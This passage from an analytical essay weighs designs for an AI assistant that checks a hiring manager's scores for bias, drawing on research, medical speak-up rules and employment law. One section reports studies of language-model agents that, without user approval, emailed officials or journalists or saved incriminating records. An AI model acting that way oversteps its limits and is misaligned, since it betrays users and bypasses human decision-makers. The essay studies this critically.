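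On scales from 1 to 7, average satisfaction with the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55 when the AI took part, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Satisfaction rose more among juniors than seniors. One junior said that the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt speaking up, did not change significantly. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

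A larger experiment tested a way to bring in the junior's own opinion. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), 96 people worked in 24 groups with the same structure. Every group had one discussion without AI and one with AI counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. It mixed these with its usual counterarguments so that the seniors could not tell that anyone in the group disagreed.

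The researchers expected that presenting juniors' views as the AI's own would protect the juniors, but it made things worse for them. Juniors whose views the AI relayed rated their psychological safety at 3.17 on average, compared with 4.25 for juniors in discussions without AI. They also felt more marginalised. Their satisfaction with the outcome averaged 3.25, compared with 5.08 for juniors in groups where the AI only made its own counterarguments. Juniors watched the seniors dismiss their opinions, and some seniors admitted doing so because the opinions seemed to come from a machine.

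That result fits Nemeth's. The relayed objections were authentic, but the seniors couldn't tell, so they treated them like the AI's routine opposition. Sincere objections apparently help little unless the listener can see that they are sincere.

The two studies provide less evidence for plain counterarguments than they seem to, because the 2026 experiment appears to include the 12 groups from 2025. The juniors' safety scores with AI counterarguments are the same in both studies to two decimal places. Neither task had a correct answer, so satisfaction is not evidence of better decisions. In the 2026 experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Feeling happier about losing the argument is a benefit to the junior, but it doesn't help applicant 143 if the score stays the same.

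Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their own, 15 read written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected, and 15 worked with an AI that raised objections on behalf of those people. The AI took a deliberately adversarial tone, posting four objections, letting the student respond, and then posting four more.

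Students who worked with the AI edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas, compared with 1.60 for those who read the instructions and 0.53 for those who reflected alone. The difference between the AI and instruction groups was not statistically significant, and both reported reconsidering their designs equally often, with an average rating of 5.47 out of 7. But students who read the instructions added significantly fewer new ideas than those who reflected alone, because some became reluctant to propose anything that might upset someone. The AI's more specific objections seemed to discourage students less.

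Nobody independently judged whether the revised designs were better. But the comparison with written instructions should matter to a freight company, because a checklist like the decision observer's might achieve much of what an AI opponent would, at almost no cost. Students could mark parts of their design as closed to criticism, and 11 of the 15 did. A hiring manager with the same option might protect the assumption that most needed challenging.

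An assistant that opposes every score might also lead the manager to check less, because the manager would assume the assistant was handling the objections. But those objections would not help the manager find unfair scores, since the assistant would have argued against applicant 143's score just as readily if it had been fair.

### Can an AI mean it?

If authentic dissent works better than assigned dissent, it matters whether an AI can dissent authentically. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their prompts told the model which side to take. That is assigned dissent by the standard of Nemeth's experiments, even if the model happened to be right. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a set of instructions for an AI tool, goes further by treating any contrary opinion from a model as constructed, and it recommends finding a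 real dissenter when the stakes are high.

Requiring a bias-checker to believe its objections seems too strict. Whether a language model has beliefs is a hard philosophical question, but an employer can ask the narrower question of whether the objection depends on the evidence. Suppose the assistant scores each file before it sees the manager's score, and objects only when the two differ by at least two points. It gives applicant 143 a 7, sees the manager's 5 and objects. The employer has told it to look for unfair scores but not what to conclude about this one, and it would not have objected if her file had been weaker.

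An assistant like this can also withdraw its objection if, for example, the manager explains that the job needs a licence that lapses after a year away from work. It therefore avoids one of Nemeth's complaints about role-players, that nobody can talk them out of their position. The manager has a reason to engage with the argument, because a good reply can change the assistant's assessment.

Human dissenters are persuasive partly because they take a risk by speaking up, and an AI risks nothing. Some of the seniors in the 2026 experiment dismissed the AI's arguments simply because they came from an AI, and they might also dismiss an assistant that gave its own honest assessment. None of the experiments described here settles whether they would. A direct test would show two groups of managers the same objection, telling one group that the assistant always argues the other side and the other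 that it objects only when it disagrees.

### Both policies on 200 files

Even if managers reacted identically to both kinds of objection, the selective assistant would do better. Suppose 28 of the manager's 200 scores are unfair, a base rate of 14%. The selective assistant objects to 40 scores, 24 of them unfair, as in the earlier example. The manager accepts three-quarters of the objections to unfair scores and a quarter of the objections to fair ones. The table applies the same acceptance rates to an assistant that argues against everything.

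| | Argues against every score | Objects only when its own assessment differs |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 200 | 40 |
| Unfair scores challenged | 28 | 24 |
| Fair scores challenged | 172 | 16 |
| Chance that a challenged score is unfair | 14% | 60% |
| Manager's time, at two minutes per objection | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Unfair scores corrected | 21 | 18 |
| Fair scores spoiled | 43 | 4 |

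An assistant that argues against every score corrects three more of the unfair scores than the selective assistant does, but it also spoils 39 more of the fair ones. The manager starts with 28 bad scores and ends up with 50, compared with 14 when using the selective assistant.

A manager who knew that the assistant always objected would probably give way less often. That wouldn't be enough, because it would also leave more unfair scores in place. For the objections to do more good than harm, the manager would have to accept objections to unfair scores more than six times as readily as objections to fair ones. This is possible, since the case against a fair score should usually be weaker. But the assistant's job is to make the best case it can, and a language model can argue fluently for almost anything, so the manager may not notice which cases are weaker.

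A selective assistant's objection is also informative in itself. When the assistant objects, the chance that the score is unfair rises from 14% to 60%, and when it doesn't, the chance falls to 2.5%. An objection from an assistant that always objects leaves the chance at 14%, so the manager can learn only from the content of the argument. Hastie describes a 1985 theoretical analysis by Calvert, which similarly implies that under many conditions a colleague who is inclined to agree with you is a more reliable source of contrary information than one who is inclined to disagree.

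Routine opposition can also work against fairness. Applicant 61 has the same gap as applicant 143, and the manager gave her an 8. If an assistant had to argue against the 8, its best argument would be the gap. It would then be urging the manager to mark down a woman for a gap the manager had been willing to overlook.

An assistant that objects selectively brings back the awkwardness that routine opposition was meant to avoid, because each objection singles out a score. Careful wording can reduce this. For example, the assistant can say, "I gave this file a 7 before seeing your 5, mainly because of her references," which describes the difference between two assessments without commenting on the manager's motives. Selective objection also depends heavily on the quality of the assistant's own assessments. If the assistant marks down women with career gaps just as the manager does, it will agree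 with the 5 and stay silent, while a devil's advocate would at least have argued for a higher score.

Routine opposition is better aimed at the scoring rule and the shortlist than at individual scores. Before the manager opens the first file, the assistant could argue against the rule that deducts two points for a long gap, and the manager would have to defend the rule or drop it. After the last file, the manager could write a short case against the shortlist, as Finchwood does with its stocks. Each exercise concentrates the argument on one important decision, as the 1980s experiments did. Debating the rule could also help all sixteen people who lost an interview because of it, while an objection to applicant 143's score would help only her.

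A company that uses both approaches should have the assistant label each challenge, so the manager knows whether the assistant is arguing against the rule as a standing step in the process or objecting to a score because its own assessment differed. Without the label, the manager may treat a real objection as routine, as the seniors did with the juniors' relayed messages.

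## The case for power to escalate or block

Whether the assistant objects once or argues against every score, only the hiring manager decides if the argument succeeds. On the third view, the person who may have made an unfair decision should not be the only judge of an objection to it. Courts bar judges from hearing cases in which they have a stake, and companies don't let managers approve their own expense claims. The hiring manager has no financial stake in applicant 143's score, but has a first judgment to defend and perhaps a prejudice they can't see.

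Supporters of this view can accept that the manager usually knows more than the AI assistant, and they don't have to let the assistant make the decision. The assistant gains only the power to require a second person to review it. That power still needs a justification, because a review takes time and can embarrass the manager.

### What justifies going further

How much the applicant stands to lose matters most. The cut-off for an interview is 7, so a dispute over whether someone deserves a 7 or an 8 changes nothing and should never go to a second person. But applicant 143's disputed 5 could deny her an interview and, with 64 interviews for a dozen posts, a roughly one-in-five chance of a job.

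It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. The company can easily change the 5 until it sends out invitations. Once other people have filled the interview slots, correcting the score means adding an interview or taking one away from someone. If the company needs a hard stop at all, it should come just before the invitations go out. If a manager finishes scoring on Friday and the invitations are not due until Monday, the manager could leave the disputed files with a colleague without delaying anyone.

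The evidence against this score is mixed. Applicants 22 and 87, both men, scored higher despite gaps as long, but so did applicant 61, a woman. The checker has enough evidence to object to the score, but not to accuse the manager of bias. If the manager had typed "will probably have another baby", that remark alone would justify sending the file to someone else immediately.

Repeated overrides can be strong evidence of bias even when each one is weak evidence. In an earlier example, the manager overrode 18 of 40 objections, or 45%. A manager who overrode objections at that rate regardless of the applicant's sex would override nine in a row about women with gaps about once in 1,300 tries. But that calculation treats the nine decisions as independent, and a single good reason, such as a licence that lapses during a gap, could explain them all. Someone should ask the manager whether there is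 such a reason before drawing conclusions.

The last consideration is whether the manager answered the objection. Escalating every override would mostly pass on mistaken objections, because the manager has already accepted most of the good ones. Twelve of those 18 overrides were appropriate, so two-thirds of the escalations would concern fair scores.

Suppose instead that the assistant escalates only when the manager gives no job-related reason. The manager might give such a reason for 10 of the 12 appropriate overrides but only 1 of the 6 bad ones. The table shows average results for the 40 flagged scores if a second reviewer is right four times out of five.

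| | No escalation | Escalate every override | Escalate unexplained overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files sent to the second reviewer | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| Unfair scores among those files | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Unfair scores left standing | 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Fair scores spoiled | 4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Total mistakes | 10 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Escalating only the unexplained overrides prevents more mistakes than escalating every override, with less than half the work. It also depends less on having a good reviewer. Escalating the seven unexplained overrides helps even if the reviewer is right only a third of the time, while escalating all of them does more good than harm only if the reviewer is right more than two-thirds of the time. However, a manager can get around the narrower policy by learning to type plausible reasons. Neither policy corrects the four fair scores that the manager made wrong by accepting false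 alarms, because both apply only when the manager overrides the checker.

### Rising force in cockpits and hospitals

Aviation and medicine already have rules for challenging someone with more authority. Under the two-challenge rule in aviation, a pilot who gets no proper response to two challenges takes over the controls, because the other pilot may be incapacitated. In the hospital version, a nurse or junior doctor raises a concern, raises it again if nobody deals with it, and then goes to a supervisor.

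The rule is one form of graded assertiveness, which means starting mildly and becoming firmer only when the milder step fails. Another is CUS, named after three increasingly firm statements: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* describes a course that teaches new nurses both techniques.

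A bias-checker could follow the same steps with the hiring manager:

| Step | A nurse questioning a dose | The assistant questioning the 5 | What ends the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Did you mean ten milligrams?" | "How does the two-year gap bear on this job?" | A reason related to the job |
| First challenge | "I'm concerned. The usual dose is one." | "Applicants 22 and 87 had gaps as long and got a 7 and an 8. This 5 looks too low." | A new score, or a relevant difference between the files |
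| Second challenge | "I'm uncomfortable giving this without an explanation." | "I don't have an answer about applicants 22 and 87. Without one, this file will go to the second reviewer." | The same |
| Escalation | The nurse calls a senior doctor. | The assistant sends the file to a named colleague and tells the manager. | The colleague's decision |
| Hard stop | "This is a safety issue. Please stop." | The system holds the invitations until the colleague has decided. | The colleague releases them. |

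The assistant makes the second challenge to ensure that the manager has noticed the first and to tell them what will happen next. That purpose distinguishes it from the nagging that the first view rules out, though the two may look alike. A relevant answer ends the exchange even if the assistant can't verify it. For example, if the manager says that a referee complained about missed deadlines, the assistant should defer.

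The hospital version, which ends with a call to another person, is a better model for the assistant than the cockpit. Both pilots want to land safely, both will suffer if they don't, and they may have only seconds to act. The hiring manager and the assistant may disagree about what fairness requires, the assistant loses nothing if it is wrong, and the company usually has days to resolve the disagreement. The other pilot can also fly the plane, while an assistant that took over the scoring would no longer be a bias-checker.

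The trials of this approach mostly concern training. The 2014 review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* found two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after training, and three in which more participants felt able to speak up. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy* (2020), Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues randomly assigned 83 nursing students to prepare for a simulation with either a paper case study or an interactive activity. That design can show which preparation works better, but not whether challenging twice and then escalating protects patients better than objecting once.

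The training studies also address the easier part of a bias-checker's problem, which is speaking up. *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* notes that hierarchy can make trainees hesitate, and that the two-challenge rule gives anaesthesia trainees a useful way to become more assertive. An AI has no career to worry about, and although sycophancy may hold it back, a company can program the steps in advance. Getting the senior person to listen is harder, and these studies provide little evidence about it. They also don't test hard stops, which in hospital software have both prevented errors and caused dangerous delays.

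### Where a concern should go

A disputed score should go first to a second reviewer, whom the company names before scoring starts. Someone who reports to the hiring manager would be a poor choice. The reviewer should score the file without seeing the manager's 5 or the assistant's objection, since they may otherwise side with a colleague or with the assistant.

An independent score also has legal value in the United States. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about bias against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for a biased supervisor's actions even when someone else makes the final decision. Courts have applied the same reasoning to Title VII. A reviewer who reads the manager's reason and approves the 5 may therefore fail to protect either the applicant or the company.

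A compliance office needs a different kind of report, perhaps once a month or at the end of each hiring round. It should cover patterns, such as the nine overrides about women with gaps, and leave out single disputes that the manager has answered. It should also include how often the second reviewer sided with the manager, so the office can see if the checker is usually wrong. If the report arrives before the interviews, it can still help applicant 143.

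Outside authorities, such as the EEOC, are for cases that the company can't or won't deal with. Suppose a director had told the manager to avoid women who might take maternity leave. A second reviewer under the same director might change nothing, and the compliance office might be afraid to act. A person who found out could go to the authorities. It is much more doubtful that the assistant should ever do so on its own.

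### When AI agents report people on their own

Language models sometimes report misconduct without being asked. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary work tasks and tools such as email in staged scenarios that contained evidence of wrongdoing. They counted it as attempted whistleblowing when a model, without the user's approval, messaged an official, a journalist or an internal authority, or saved incriminating correspondence somewhere it was not supposed to.

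Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Instructions that encouraged the model to act morally raised them substantially. More complex tasks lowered them. Providing more tools and a detailed workflow also lowered them, by giving the model more obvious things to do instead of reporting.

These results are worrying because whether a bias-checker reports the hiring manager could depend on a phrase in its instructions or on how much other work it has, neither of which has anything to do with how badly the manager behaved. The effect of the workflow is more encouraging, since it suggests that a checker with a clear procedure for handling concerns would be less likely to improvise. However, the models in the study are now a year or more old, and none of them was assigned to check for bias.

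Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents sometimes have a duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing, but that this duty doesn't permit "random snitching". They outline three levels of escalation, starting with the organisation's own compliance staff, then an independent auditor, then a regulator. An agent reports to the compliance staff first unless the case is urgent, and the report moves up a level if the current one doesn't act within set limits.

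Before a report counts as protected whistleblowing, it has to pass several tests:

- The agent had legitimate access to the information it disclosed.
- The report alleges a non-trivial wrong.
- The allegation is coherent, and reliable evidence does not contradict it.
- The agent used an authorised channel at the right level.

A report that passes goes to investigators under a pseudonym. A report that breaks confidentiality outside the authorised channels counts as an unauthorised disclosure and leads to a sanction. The third test would be useful in the hiring manager's case, because a checker alleging that the manager marks down women for gaps would have to account for applicant 61 and her score of 8.

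The scheme covers reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the AI. Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosures about the user as exceptions to confidentiality, which need their own justification. In the freight company the manager is the user, so the ladder would apply to the director's instruction about maternity leave but not to the manager's 5.

The company can justify referring the dispute over the 5 by deciding in advance which disputes the assistant will refer and telling the manager. A referral is then part of the assistant's assigned job, so it doesn't betray a confidence, even if the manager dislikes it.

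The case for letting the assistant contact a regulator is weaker. It sees only the files and may misread a lawful policy. A company could also decide not to use a checker at all if it feared the software might email the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive requires internal and external reporting channels and protects people who use them from retaliation. But as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether someone who delegates the reporting to an AI is protected, and who is liable if the AI's report is wrong. Until those questions are answered, the assistant should hand its evidence to a person who can decide whether to report it externally.

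### What Chinese courts add

The Chinese court warnings described earlier are the nearest existing system to a checker that can escalate. Their main lesson for an employer is that it matters who chooses the comparison. Luo found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as "similar". Judges must look up the cases the system selects before they rule, and some platforms propose corrections automatically. Judges must also justify departures to the court's leadership, so the people who hear the justification may be the same people who set the standard.

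One provincial High Court told Luo the change was a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo thinks appeals are becoming less meaningful because the original decision already has the algorithm's authority behind it. A second reviewer at the freight company could become just as redundant if the file included the assistant's comparison.

A person can lose control of a decision and still be responsible for it. China's top judge said in March that judges alone, not algorithms, bear judicial responsibility (Caixin Global, 2026). A judge can therefore have to answer for a ruling that an AI system pushed them towards. The hiring manager would be in the same position if the second reviewer raised applicant 143's score and the manager still had to defend the shortlist. The fix is simple in principle. Whoever makes the final decision on a disputed score should sign for it.

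### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act classes many AI systems used in recruitment as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as the date these requirements start to apply to employment systems. A private company's system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

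Whether a bias-checker is high-risk depends largely on when it acts and what it assesses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exempt a tool that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data, but not one that looks for deviations before recruitment is complete while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that amounts to profiling. The draft also treats almost any scoring of candidates as an evaluation under the high-risk rules. An assistant that gives applicant 143 its own score of 7 would therefore probably be high-risk, even though the manager makes the decision.

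Reports about the manager could cause a separate problem, because systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance are also on the high-risk list. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, expected the final guidelines by the end of this year, so details may change. But the draft gives employers a reason to prefer anonymised audits after decisions are made, which would not help applicant 143.

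The Act's rule on human oversight limits blocks without forbidding them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A block that nobody could lift would break this rule, but one that the second reviewer can lift seems compatible with it, because the company chooses who oversees the system and does not have to choose the hiring manager.

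The July regulation also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include strong security, deletion afterwards and no access for other parties, so the assistant could not pass an applicant's ethnicity to an outside auditor. The provision seems mainly aimed at bias in AI systems, and it is unclear whether it covers a tool that checks a human manager.

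Employers' liability for discrimination affects the case for escalation. Under Title VII in the US, an employer is generally liable when a manager discriminates in hiring, even if nobody senior knew. British law is similar, but an employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. In the US, knowledge can increase the damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages where an employer discriminates despite perceiving a risk that it is breaking federal law. It also held that an employer's good-faith efforts to comply can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's decision.

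A log of nine overrides would help an applicant's lawyer if nobody had reviewed them, but it would help the company if it showed that a second reviewer had examined them promptly. An employer that installs a checker but has nobody review its objections may be in a worse legal position than one with no checker. This is a strong practical argument for escalation, although it could also persuade a cautious employer to keep no log.

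### Limits on correcting a disparity

The company also has to be careful about how it fixes a problem. In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer may not take such a race-conscious step unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that a statistical disparity alone is not enough.

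*Ricci* concerned race, but Title VII also covers sex. If women lose more interviews than men because of the manager's two-point deduction, the company can't simply add points to women's scores to compensate. Even dropping the deduction for everyone could be risky if the company does so after scoring and only because of the effect on women, since New Haven also threw out everyone's results. Dropping it because gaps don't predict job performance would be easier to defend.

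The Court left employers free to consider fairness to all groups while they design a test, which is another reason for the assistant to challenge the scoring rule before the manager opens the first file.

Correcting unequal treatment is less delicate. If the manager would have given a man with applicant 143's record a 7, giving her a 7 removes a preference rather than creating one. The second reviewer should record that reason, because a man who loses an interview to her could also sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof.

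### False accusations, due process and candour

Critics of escalation worry first about false accusations. Even under the more selective policy, two of the seven files that reach the second reviewer are fair. A colleague who receives several files marked "possible bias" may start to think of the manager as biased, whatever the outcome. Mixing the disputed files with a few undisputed ones and asking for fresh scores would avoid most of this harm to the manager's reputation, though the reviewer would have more to read. The reviewer would not need to know which scores the assistant had questioned, or why.

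A report to the compliance office can't be anonymous in the same way, because its purpose is to identify a pattern in one manager's decisions. The manager should therefore see the evidence and be able to respond before the checker submits the report. The manager should also be able to have mistakes corrected, and a person should decide what the pattern means. A company that would discipline a manager based on a count of flags should not let its checker report to the compliance office.

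Loss of candour is harder to fix. "Gap in CV" is a poor reason, but it is probably honest, and it let the assistant find the comparison with applicants 22 and 87. A manager who expects others to read the reasons may write "limited recent experience" instead. The score would be the same, but the assistant would have less information to work with. The manager may also stop asking useful questions, such as "Am I being too hard on people with gaps?", if the answer might end up in a file.

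The company can reduce this loss by keeping the first challenge private and promising not to pass on questions that the manager asks voluntarily. It can't promise complete secrecy, because a court may order it to hand over the records. Some managers will become more guarded under any system with power to escalate. Whether escalation is worth this loss depends on how many unanswered objections are right. The company can estimate that by having the second reviewer score a sample of disputed files before it gives the assistant power to escalate them.

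## The case for showing people their own record

On the fourth view, the assistant shows the hiring manager a summary of all the scores instead of objecting to applicant 143's. The summary might read, "You would interview 36% of the men and 28% of the women. The difference comes from the two points you take off for long gaps." The assistant may also show what a fairer rule would look like. The manager then decides whether to change the rule, rescore some files or carry on as before.

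A manager can justify almost any single score, but a pattern is harder to explain away. Carey Morewedge, who led the research described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, points out that bias is hard to prove in one hiring decision but can show up across many. How many decisions it takes to detect bias depends on the size of the bias and the quality of the comparison.

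Supporters also hope that the lesson will last. An objection to one score corrects that score at most, but a manager who discovers a habit of marking people down for employment gaps may drop it, even in interviews without the assistant.

### Fair machine guidance

Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, built a system to teach this kind of lesson. They compared ordinary AI advice to training wheels that never come off, and wanted people to judge fairly without help afterwards.

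Yang and colleagues started from a psychological theory that people can correct a bias only if they notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their judgments accordingly. Diversity training often covers only the first two. They cite a company that told employees their scores on a test of unconscious gender bias and gave them a course on stereotypes. The employees' attitudes improved, but they were no more likely to select women as mentors.

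For the hiring manager, the system would work like this:

1. The manager scores a batch of files, and a program fits a simple statistical model that predicts which applicants the manager would interview. The model gives each fact in the file a weight, so it would show a large negative weight for long gaps.
2. The program fits a second model to the same decisions, with a penalty for violating demographic parity. In this example the second model could satisfy parity by ignoring gaps, since 40% of each group would then get interviews.
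3. The program looks for the most instructive files. For each one, it calculates how the first model's weights would change after one training step on the fairer answer. If the new weights are w′ and the fair model's weights are w*, it picks the files that make the squared distance ‖w′ − w*‖² smallest.
4. The manager sees those files with advice such as, "You rejected this applicant. To be fairer, you should have offered an interview." Next to each file are the facts that matter most in the manager's own model and in the fair one.
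5. The manager scores more files, and the program updates both models and chooses new examples.

Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the favourable rate for the advantaged group minus the rate for the other group. The manager's score would be 0.36 − 0.28, or 0.08. To find people prone to bias, the researchers gave 459 people in Japan a preliminary test and kept only those who scored at least 0.03. After further screening, 99 completed the experiment. Most played a landlord guessing which prospective tenants had high incomes, and were told to pick the same proportion of white and non-white people. The rest judged credit risk, with the same instruction about men and women.

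Forty-nine participants received the full guidance. The other 50 saw only their own rates, for example that they had predicted high incomes for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of non-white people. Everyone went through five rounds of feedback, each followed by 20 more judgments, and then took a final test of 100 judgments.

Many people in both groups became fairer, but the guidance did not reduce unfairness significantly more than the plain numbers did. It is unclear how much either method helped, because every group received feedback and the researchers had selected people for their high scores, some of which would have fallen on a second test anyway. The final test also reused the profiles from the earlier rounds, so it can't show whether the lesson carried over to new profiles.

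The two groups did reason differently. Those who received guidance became less confident that their decisions were fair, and they made more changes to the facts they relied on. Nineteen of the 49 noticed a specific bias in their own criteria, such as giving too much weight to education, compared with three of the 50 who saw only numbers. Fourteen of those 50 objected to equalising rates at all, and many of the others just adjusted how many people they picked from each group.

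This difference matters despite the equal scores, because the unfairness score can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. The hiring manager could bring it to zero by dropping the deduction for gaps. The manager could also do so by keeping the deduction and adding points to women's scores until 36 of them got interviews, but that would be disparate treatment. Showing the manager only percentages encourages the second response. Guidance makes the first more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Most people who received guidance still adjusted by favouring the disadvantaged group, which Yang and colleagues warn can go too far.

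People can also learn the wrong things from the fair model. The researchers chose profiles so that the same share of each group had high incomes, which made equal rates compatible with accurate answers. A freight company can't arrange its applicants that way. Some of the model's predictions were also strange. One participant could not see why it was fair to predict a high income for someone from Taiwan and a low one for someone from the United States. The researchers excluded people who were already fairer than the "fair" model in a preliminary test. A company using the method would need the same check, or it might teach a fair manager to be less fair.

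A model of someone's criteria can also be used to manipulate them. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) estimated what 167 people paid attention to when making judgments, then showed them AI predictions with explanations. The predictions stayed the same, but the researchers adjusted some explanations to highlight the facts each person already cared about. When the explanations leaned heavily towards a person's criteria, people agreed with the AI significantly more often about strangers' incomes and about who would want a second date. They did not agree more often about which defendants would reoffend, but they trusted the AI more.

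An assistant that had learned how much the hiring manager valued references could make any suggestion more persuasive by mentioning them. When Yang, Kagawa and Baba told participants about the adjustment, 95.2% considered disclosure necessary in high-stakes settings. The manager should at least know how the assistant chooses what to highlight.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

*Noise* pointed out that people recognise bias more easily in others than in themselves. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) tested whether an algorithm could help people recognise their own biases, in nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent different Airbnb listings. Each listing had a star rating and a host's name that suggested the host was Black or white.

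The researchers then explained how a host's race might affect such ratings. They showed participants a set of ratings and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings. Some participants saw their own ratings, labelled as their own. Others saw their own ratings but read that they came from an algorithm or another person, and another group saw ratings from a real algorithm trained on their choices. Participants saw more bias when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. A cash bonus for matching another participant's assessment of the same ratings did not remove the difference.

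Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, explains that people use different evidence to judge their own bias than to judge an algorithm's. To judge themselves, they try to remember whether they thought about race, and usually conclude that they didn't. They can't do this with an algorithm, so they look at its results. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and their corrected ratings were less biased if they believed an algorithm had produced the originals.

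A bias-checker could use this effect without deceiving anyone. It could train a model on the manager's first 100 scores, run it on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex, and report, "A model that copies your scoring scores the women 1.5 points lower." The manager would then judge results rather than search their own mind for a bad intention.

However, Morewedge also found that people blame the algorithm. A manager might agree that the copy is biased but attribute the bias to faulty software. The last experiment measured corrections to existing ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants would have treated the next Black host differently.

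A related method is to warn people about bias at the moment they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People showed less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they worked alone. But the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations, and decisions were almost as fair with those recommendations alone as with the chart added. The warning was also about the AI's bias, and people probably accept that more easily than a warning about their own.

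### Two files side by side

If the manager is inconsistent rather than biased, a summary by sex would show nothing wrong. For a mismatch like applicant 61's score of 8 and applicant 143's score of 5, the assistant could put both files on the screen and ask the manager to look again.

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, tested a similar idea with 643 people who estimated the prices of New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways:

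- One group reviewed the estimates one at a time.
- A second also reviewed them one at a time, but with a price estimate from a machine.
- A third reviewed random pairs of apartments.
- A fourth reviewed pairs that they had ranked differently from most people.
- A fifth reviewed the same kind of pairs, and the researchers told them that their ranking was unusual.

People who saw the machine's estimates or the selected pairs changed more of their answers than people who reviewed one estimate at a time. Their final estimates were also more accurate and more consistent with one another. The machine's estimates had the larger effect, but a company would need to know the right answers to build such a machine, and nobody knows the right score for applicant 143. Telling people that their ranking was unusual made no significant difference, so showing them the comparison may be enough, without accusing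 them of inconsistency.

The method depends on how the assistant picks the pairs. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues picked them using the majority's view of which apartment was worth more. If most managers at the freight company marked women down for gaps, an assistant using the same procedure would ask a manager who didn't to reconsider. The assistant could instead look for contradictions within one manager's own scores, though this experiment did not test that.

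### Referees and teachers

The laboratory studies involved people with little at stake. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) examined people doing their real jobs, as referees in the National Basketball Association (NBA). An earlier study by two of the three researchers had found that between 1991 and 2002, players were called for about 4% more fouls when all the referees were of another race than when all were of their own. In May 2007 the finding made the front page of the *New York Times*, and star players commented on it.

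The bias was 0.230 extra fouls per 48 minutes of play in the four seasons before the publicity and almost exactly zero in the four seasons after it. The change was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, although a season-by-season test also found a shift in 2007. The most biased referees had not left, and the league had not put together more racially mixed crews. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives.

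Pope and colleagues concluded that individual referees had probably changed how they made decisions once they knew about the bias. The published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious, saying that players may have adapted or that referees may have felt pressure from the league, and it attributes the result to greater scrutiny. The study is therefore weaker evidence for a private summary than it first appears. The publicity was also national and about referees as a group, and Pope and colleagues say it is an open question whether telling individuals privately would work as well. The ICLR trial found that private comments can change reviews, but those comments were about single reviews, not a reviewer's record.

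*Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing personal feedback. Teachers in Italian schools gave immigrant students lower grades than native students of comparable ability. The researchers measured teachers' stereotypes with the Implicit Association Test, which infers unconscious associations from how easily people pair words or images. In the first of two experiments, teachers who learned their own result before assigning grades had a smaller grade gap between native and immigrant students.

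The second experiment compared showing teachers their own results with giving them generic advice about avoiding bias. On average the two had similar effects, but teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded only to their own results. General advice lets a biased person assume the problem lies with someone else. This finding may be the best evidence for the fourth view, because those teachers are the people a bias-checker most needs to reach.

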